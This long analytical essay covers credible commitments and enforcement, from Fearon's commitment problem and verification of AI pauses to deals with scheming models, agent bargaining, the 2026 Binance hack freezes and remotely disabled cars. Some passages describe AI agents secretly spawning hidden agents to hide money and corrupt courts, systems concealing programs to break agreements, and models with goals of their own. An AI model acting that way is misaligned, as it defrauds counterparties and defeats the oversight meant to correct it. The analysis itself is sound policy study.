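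### A rising power's promise

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by settling on terms close to the likely outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) offers reasons why governments sometimes fight anyway. One is that governments hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve. Another is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other.

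Suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields 10 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The territory is then worth 100 today. A war would cost each side 20, and the winner would keep the territory for good. The rising country has a 20 percent chance of winning now and will have a 70 percent chance from next year.

| What happens | Declining country gets | Rising country gets |
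|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 | 0 |
| Peace, with a permanent 70–30 split | 70 | 30 |
| Peace now, new demands next year | 19 at most | 81 at least |

Both countries prefer the permanent split to a war. But next year a war will be worth only 10 to the declining country, so the rising country can demand everything above that, whatever it promises today. Even if the declining country keeps all of this year's income, it ends up with 19. It therefore attacks now, while a war is still worth 60.

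Write p₁ and p₂ for the rising country's chance of winning now and later, d for the weight on next year, and c for the declining country's cost of war, measured in years of income from the territory. Fearon proves that the declining country attacks if

dp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

In the example, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.02.

Better monitoring wouldn't prevent this war, because the rising country openly asks for new terms, as a buyer does in a hold-up, rather than cheating in secret. Both governments would learn nothing new from a device that detected every breach.

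First strikes create a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Future dealings can't stop them from shooting, however much they care about the future, because Telser's kind of agreement relies on the victim surviving to withhold trade.

German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that rising powers, first strikes and strategic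 territory all cause wars by the same basic mechanism.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI. A country about to develop much stronger AI than its rival can't easily promise credibly not to exploit that advantage, so the rival may attack first.

### How AI systems might bind themselves

Powerful AI systems with no authority above them could face the same problem. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) examines whether they could make credible promises that people can't.

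The parties might read each other's code, as the programs in a program equilibrium do. Large trained networks are probably too complicated for that, and two systems with different training may understand each other less well than two people, who share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate. Later systems might redesign themselves to be readable so that others trust them more. But a system could have tampered with its surroundings before the redesign, for instance by hiding a second program designed to break the agreement.

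Systems that can't read each other could jointly build a much more capable one to judge whether each is sincere. It wouldn't need any power to punish. But nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be, and running it might cost more than the deals are worth. Biologists still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. (A commenter replied that they know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI system could examine every weight of another.)

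Chains of trust might require fewer resources. If system A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, then A and C can deal through B. Whether such links exist depends largely on luck.

An automatic device can be easier to trust than its owner because it is simpler. The Soviet Union, for example, apparently built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. But simple devices can't express complicated deals. Unusual weather has also contributed to false alarms that nearly led to a launch.

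A principal can also appoint a delegate with different goals, such as a manager whose only task is to keep a company in a market, regardless of profit. A rival's threat of a price war is less likely to work on that manager. This only helps if the rival can verify the manager's goals, which is as hard as verifying the principal's.

Reputation is least effective at enforcing agreements when the stakes are highest. A system might keep every small promise, then break a major one when doing so lets it eliminate every rival that could punish it.

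The post concludes that cooperative commitments may be easier to make than threats, because verifying a commitment often requires work from the other side, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. This is reassuring only where verification takes a lot of work. The post makes an exception for simple automatic devices, and a threat written as a smart contract falls under that exception because the target can read it without anyone's help.

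### Promises about the period after advanced AI

Delay can make agreements impossible. Suppose two AI companies each have an even chance of winning a market worth 100. Both might prefer a guaranteed 50 to the gamble, but once one has won, it would rather keep the full 100. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this case for agreeing on some matters before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

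The winner of the market would gain 50 by breaking the agreement, and by then it would have very capable AI agents. If those agents were willing to break the law, the loser's right to sue might be worth little. An agent instructed to enrich the winner's shareholders could create a second agent that secretly earned money and paid it straight to them, so the loser could win its case and find nothing to collect. The winner's agents might also corrupt the court proceedings.

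The companies could reduce this danger by agreeing to use only agents that obey the law, and by instructing those agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. They could also agree not to use AI against each other in a dispute unless both had access to the same system. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could examine the agents and their training. But even an inspector who knew exactly which model was running couldn't be sure it would obey the law in every situation.

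This remedy would work better for companies than for governments. A government can change the laws that its agents obey, so its agents would have to follow the treaty even if it later ordered them not to. A rival would need access to some of that government's most secret systems to check that they would.

### Checking a pause in AI development

Governments could also agree to limit AI itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret advance becomes faster the longer the pause lasts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen capabilities if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years in.

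As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes too expensive to justify after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months. Doubling the cost rules out a voluntary pause from the start.

The figures are illustrative and depend on assumed costs and benefits, but none is close to the five years in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, while governments may worry more that inspectors will learn military secrets.

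Inspectors can already visit data centres, measure their power use and study trade in chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are still at the research stage. These include chips that record how much computing they do, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware.

Remote attestation is awkward between rivals because each would have to trust the chip's maker, which might be a company in the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers without relying on chips that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to check that these records matched the work a country had declared, and that this work was allowed.

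Counting AI chips may also miss some violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a country could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Better algorithms could let a violator use fewer chips, so a lasting halt might have to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, some of which aren't ready for use. Several, such as whistleblowers, search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering, depend more on people than on machines.

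### The Trump–Xi talks of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after returning from the trip. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

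Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026).

The United States and China have put earlier understandings in writing. In November 2024 the White House announced that Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary contained a similar statement. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, published in September 2026 by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the results of a Trump–Xi summit. They include regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and either government can find out whether the channel exists by using it.

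The military agreement would be much harder to check. The governments would have to define "major" and "involved," since an officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved in some sense. Neither government is likely to let the other examine its weapons software. Even if an inspector confirmed that a weapon requires a human's approval before it fires, that wouldn't show whether the officer had thought about the decision, or whether engineers would remove the requirement during a war.

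Each government has its own reasons to keep people in control of its forces, and to that extent the agreement may hold without verification. A government will be most tempted to break it if waiting for a human makes its weapons slower than the other side's.

### Promises to AI systems

Developers may want to make deals with their own models. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers models that have goals of their own but are too weak to seize power. Such a model might admit to its goals, or help its developer guard against more dangerous models, in return for something it wants.

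An AI model offered a contract would have good reason to doubt the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to models when testing them, and that developers largely control what a model sees and believes. A signed contract, a bank statement and a news report might all be text that a tester wrote. Attestation doesn't solve this, because the model usually learns the result from more text. A model that browses the internet freely and talks to people by video would be harder to deceive than one that receives only short, filtered messages. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses ways to mark honest messages, which can work only if nobody puts the mark on a false one.

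A party has to promise more when the other side doubts it will deliver. Suppose a model has to give up something it values at 70 in return for a promise of something it values at 100. It should accept only if it thinks the developer is at least 70 percent likely to deliver. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, the developer has to promise something it values at 350.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which a model agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. The model would receive payment only if people could verify that it had complied and would spend the resources acceptably. Redwood Research suggests paying the model by donating to a foundation that would spend the money on the model's aims. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

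A foundation with human trustees acting for the model can own money and sue the developer, which again relies on a court. The trustees could betray the model too, so someone else would need the right to sue them.

None of this helps if the model doesn't believe the foundation exists. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the model doesn't have to rely on a promise about the distant future. It also isn't clear what a developer could offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of what an AI wants, and a model that wants nothing has no reason to make a deal.

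### Retaliation, deposits and disarmament

Without a court, evidence of a breach is useful only to those who can act on it. In Gan's model, monitoring deters a country from secretly advancing its AI because the other country would respond by restarting its own development. This works only if the other country discovers the breach in time and restarting is worth the added danger. Clear evidence might also persuade other countries to impose penalties. But a party can't retaliate if the breach destroys it, as when a developer deletes an AI model.

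A deposit can deter a breach however weak the victim is. In the territorial dispute, the rising country gains 60 next year by demanding 90 instead of 30, so a deposit worth more than 60 would deter it. A smart contract could hold the money where neither government could reach it. It would be difficult to find an oracle that both governments trusted to report whether either had demanded new terms.

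The rising country could instead give up some of its future strength, which Fearon notes may be in its interest because it can avoid an attack. In the example, it would have to limit its chance of winning next year to about 24 percent instead of 70. It would give up nearly all of its expected rise, but it could still get as much as 40 from the territory, compared with 0 from a war. Inspectors can watch a country destroy missiles or AI chips, although they may not know how many others it has hidden.

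## Whether automated enforcement reduces coercion or moves it

Courts enforce contracts by threatening to take property from people who don't comply. If programs can hold deposits and make payments, fewer agreements may need that threat. Some writers hope for more, and expect bargaining between AI agents to settle many conflicts that governments now handle through regulation.

### Bargaining instead of regulation

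The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, private deals could settle many conflicts over things like pollution. Suppose a delivery truck saves $5 by driving down a residential street, but its fumes do $8 of harm to the residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck won't pay the $8 they would demand, so it takes another route. If the truck has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it $6 to stay away, which leaves both sides better off. The truck stays away in either case, and the right determines only whether the residents have to pay for that.

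But if the deal costs 4 to arrange, that is more than the combined gain of 3, so a truck with a right to the street drives through. A government could ban trucks instead, which gives the better result here but the wrong one for a truck that would save 20.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make such deals easy enough to replace many blanket rules. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one example, a family's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street because their child has asthma. Each truck's agent then decides whether to pay or take another route.

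Software may well make finding the residents and agreeing on a price almost free. Krier is more cautious about enforcement. Enforcing a tiny deal can cost more than the deal is worth, and Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems for such cases. But a company might still refuse to pay, so Krier calls enforcing contracts through courts "a non-negotiable role for the state."

Escrow can make a truck operator keep a promise, but an operator who never made one has no deposit to lose. Residents can sell access to the street only if someone can stop trucks from using it without paying. Coasean bargaining therefore depends on rights that somebody enforces against people who haven't agreed to anything. Krier would start from existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them. The choice of starting rights affects who gets richer and what they can afford to bid later.

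Some of Krier's remedies are also more coercive than they look. A developer who needs every homeowner's consent may meet one who demands an absurd price. Krier suggests voluntary bargaining clubs that make the developer a single offer, but also suggests charging each owner a recurring fee proportional to the price they claim. At 1 percent, an owner who claims $10 million would pay $100,000 a year, even if they just didn't want to sell. This fee is a tax, and collecting it requires the same power as collecting any other tax.

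### A plan for contracts without intermediaries

The British research agency ARIA is paying for some of the technology such bargaining would need. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026), by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, sets out the reasoning behind the funding programme, which has a budget of nearly £50 million according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The aim is for agents to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries." Obadia and Greco use "contract" broadly enough to include a security protocol between two programs.

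An agent would first turn its user's vague wishes into precise rules about what it may do or reveal. It would then negotiate a shared set of rules with the other agents, choose or design a protocol that carries them out, and report back in a form the user can check. The protocol could rely on secure hardware for low-stakes deals and on cryptographic proofs for higher-stakes ones.

Most of ARIA's examples concern preventing a breach, so there would be nothing to punish. A lender could examine a borrower's financial history and then prove that it had deleted the data. If the proof is sound, the borrower doesn't need to sue. ARIA also uses Krier's example of a truck, and observes that nobody would draft a contract over two pence of pollution. Courts were never an option for deals that small, so automatic enforcement would add protection without replacing any.

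ARIA offers much less for when something goes wrong. Its programme lists dispute resolution as one item that a contract language should cover, and has yet to settle how agents will deal with regulators and existing institutions. Obadia and Greco also warn that agents skilled in cryptography could form cartels against people, and that unequal access to such agents would worsen inequality.

The programme plans to test its tools in a public competition called the Arena. Agents will score points for completing tasks and for following their security rules, while opposing teams try to make them break those rules. ARIA expects to open the Arena in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

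### The institutions that agents would need

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that markets depend on law well before anyone breaks a contract. Trade requires rules about who owns what, which promises are binding, and when an agent's actions bind its principal. Even private credit ratings depend on legal identities that governments register. AI agents have no such system, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make someone accountable for them.

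A government could require a person or company to register each agent and answer for everything the agent does. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control, and a principal who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee little of what the agent will do.

Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as a legal person, as it does a company. The agent would then need its own assets that a court, or some digital equivalent, could seize. Holding those assets would be a burden much like posting a deposit.

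Reputation needs institutions too, because somebody has to keep the records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can tamper with their own records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among players with long careers, but it sometimes survives when careers are of medium length. Telser's theory holds that a long future keeps sellers honest, but it doesn't help if sellers can erase their records.

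*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building markets for agents deliberately, with ways to steer them. A marketplace could give an agent a signed credential for each completed sale, and the agent could show these credentials to later customers. Regulators could revoke credentials, expel agents that break the rules, and perhaps make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

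Automated systems would monitor the trading. When they flagged something, another system could freeze the account or transaction while it gathered evidence, and people would review only the most difficult or important cases. Tomašev and colleagues want this speed because of events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase about $1 trillion of the value of American shares in minutes.

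Under this arrangement, the overseer freezes a payment before any hearing. Suppose agents make a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. An overseer that catches 95 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of honest payments would freeze 95 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones. More than nine in ten of the people affected would have done nothing wrong, and most would never reach a human reviewer unless there were a cheap way to appeal.

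Easier bargaining may also favour whoever has the best agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. They suggest giving everyone's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources, but concede that a stronger agent would use it more effectively. Krier suggests public vouchers for basic agents. Either scheme needs a public body, or something like one, to decide what people receive.

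### The theft from Binance

In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" and argues that "a human process is actually a security feature." A bank clerk who notices a strange payment can hold it back, but a program will make the payment if the code allows it.

This view gained some support on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Much of it was in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. The smart contracts that run the stablecoins of the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, let the issuer block any address. Weeks and Kharif (2026) report in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes and that Circle froze $1.1 billion, after requests from Binance and the US government. Novaknown's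 *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a lower total for the funds frozen, about $1.8 billion in the first 40 minutes. The thieves also held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

Some of the stolen assets were on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's security council can change the network's software in an emergency. The council changed it temporarily and moved about $30 million of the assets without the thieves' key. It had done the same in April after a theft from another program, KelpDAO, when it moved about 30,766 ether, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

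Within a week, issuers and the council had frozen or seized about 44 percent of what the thieves took from Binance. After the Bybit theft of 2025, the recovery rate was about 3 percent, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The comparison overstates the success of the Binance response a little, since frozen money hasn't yet been recovered. It still suggests that people who can override a program can prevent large losses, though people can also be a weakness, as they were at Bybit.

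Freezing the assets didn't settle who should get them. A court in Abu Dhabi's financial zone gave the holders six weeks to hand over the assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the recovered assets will be kept separate while the parties litigate over ownership.

Arbitrum's token holders had to vote on releasing the assets. Binance estimated that the whole process would take about 49 days, according to the Taiwanese report 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Binance promised to pause the transfer if a court order prohibited it, and to cover the Arbitrum Foundation and council members against legal claims under New York law. In December the vote exceeded its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give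 Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

### Who can freeze, rewrite or exclude

The power to freeze stolen funds can also harm innocent people. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets frozen that day did not belong to the hackers. EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses holding more than $2.24 billion over 12 months, and that it has unblocked only 3.6 percent of all the addresses it ever blocked. This low rate doesn't measure how many freezes were mistakes, because thieves have little reason to appeal and innocent owners may not be able to afford to.

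The state often requests the freeze. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, lists law enforcement requests as the most common reason for one. Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion by April 2026, including over $2.1 billion connected with American law enforcement, according to FXStreet (2026). Until recently, Circle waited for a court order, by which time the money could be gone. Acting on a request is faster, but nobody hears the owner's side before the freeze.

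If an escrow program holds the buyer's 100 in a stablecoin and the issuer blocks the program's address, the program can't pay the seller or refund the buyer. The freeze would also hold up every other job that shares the program. The parties could use ether instead, but its price might fall before the seller gets paid. They have few other choices, since the main tokens of Tether and Circle make up 86 percent of all stablecoins in circulation.

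The people who run a ledger have power over it too. Reversing the DAO theft required most of Ethereum's network to agree, while on Arbitrum nine people were enough. According to Basis Desk, 79 of 83 networks like Arbitrum give users no time to withdraw their money before a software change takes effect.

A chip maker could certify false reports, and it could also revoke the certificate of a genuine chip. An honest seller's agent running on that chip would then fail attestation, and buyers who deal only with attested agents would turn it away. A government with authority over the chip maker could order the revocation.

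A marketplace can exclude a seller by closing its account. For a seller with a d of 0.9 who earns 30 per job, future jobs are worth 270 today. If the seller can't work anywhere else, the marketplace could demand nearly all of that to keep the account open. If the seller could move to a rival and earn 25 per job, exclusion would cost it only 45, and the marketplace could demand no more than that. The portable credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose would therefore protect sellers, unless a single body could revoke them everywhere.

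### Cars that a lender can switch off

Szabo's hypothetical car that locks out an owner who stops paying now exists. By 2014, American lenders had fitted about two million cars with devices that can prevent the engine from starting, according to *The New York Times*. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan company, USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars at least 7,500 times, in some cases when the borrower wasn't in default.

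A driver whose lender remotely disables the car may miss work or a hospital appointment, and has to prove any mistake afterwards. The lender is using force of a kind, even though no police officer or judge is involved, because it takes away something the driver needs until the driver pays. American lenders could already repossess a car without a hearing if they did it peacefully, but the expense used to protect debtors from harsh treatment over small breaches. A lender won't spend $400 to repossess a car over a $100 payment that is three days late, but sending a signal to disable it costs almost nothing.

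Remote disabling can also help borrowers. In an experiment in Uganda, Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram studied loans for school fees, secured on home solar systems that the lender could switch off remotely. Securing the loans this way reduced defaults by 19 percentage points, and access to the loans increased school enrolment. Families with little else to offer as collateral could borrow because the lender could enforce the loan cheaply.

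The abuses are easier to limit if lenders have to pay for mistakes. Suppose a lender gains 20 by disabling the car of someone who is in default, but owes 500 for disabling one by mistake. It should use the device only when it is at least 96 percent sure. Grace periods and an emergency override would help too. But a lender is unlikely to fine itself, so someone else has to hear the driver's complaint and make the lender pay.

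### Where courts are still needed

The table compares the three kinds of enforcement as they usually work.

| | Courts | Reputation | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | Can question witnesses and demand documents | Relies on what traders see and hear | Can check digital facts, but needs an oracle for others |
| Judgement | Judges interpret the terms and give reasons | Each trader decides whom to blame | Code applies a fixed rule or an AI judge's ruling |
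| Sanction | Damages and seizure of property | Loss of future business | Loss of a deposit, a blocked payment or a disabled device |
| Flexibility | Can fill gaps and excuse a breach | Traders can forgive or renegotiate | Only what the code or its controllers allow |
| Cost | High for each dispute | Low for each dispute, but a good name takes time to build | Low for each transaction, but deposits tie up money |
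| Protection of weaker parties | Legal protections, for those who can afford to use them | Little for newcomers or people with few alternatives | Little, unless the designers build it in |
| Reach over physical property | Officials can seize it | None | Only things with a lock or switch that a program controls |

Automated enforcement reduces the need for courts most when both sides can lock up enough money and a program can check the result. Examples include selling digital files, finding a timetable that meets fixed constraints, and lending against cryptocurrency. Small jobs between strangers also benefit, although few people would have sued over them anyway.

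Courts remain necessary for contracts that depend on physical property, long-term cooperation or personal circumstances. A program can hold the payment for a house or a roof repair, but it can't evict an occupant or make a builder return. Employment contracts need someone to judge whether a dismissal was fair. Courts are also needed when a deal affects people who never agreed to it, such as neighbors or the other creditors of a bankrupt firm.

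Automated enforcement also creates new work for courts, because people will want to challenge frozen money, closed accounts and disabled cars. The number of ordinary disputes could rise too. If agents make 100 million contracts where people used to make 1 million, and the share that ends in a dispute falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the number of disputes still grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Most would involve too little money to justify hiring a lawyer, so the parties would need a much cheaper way to get a hearing.
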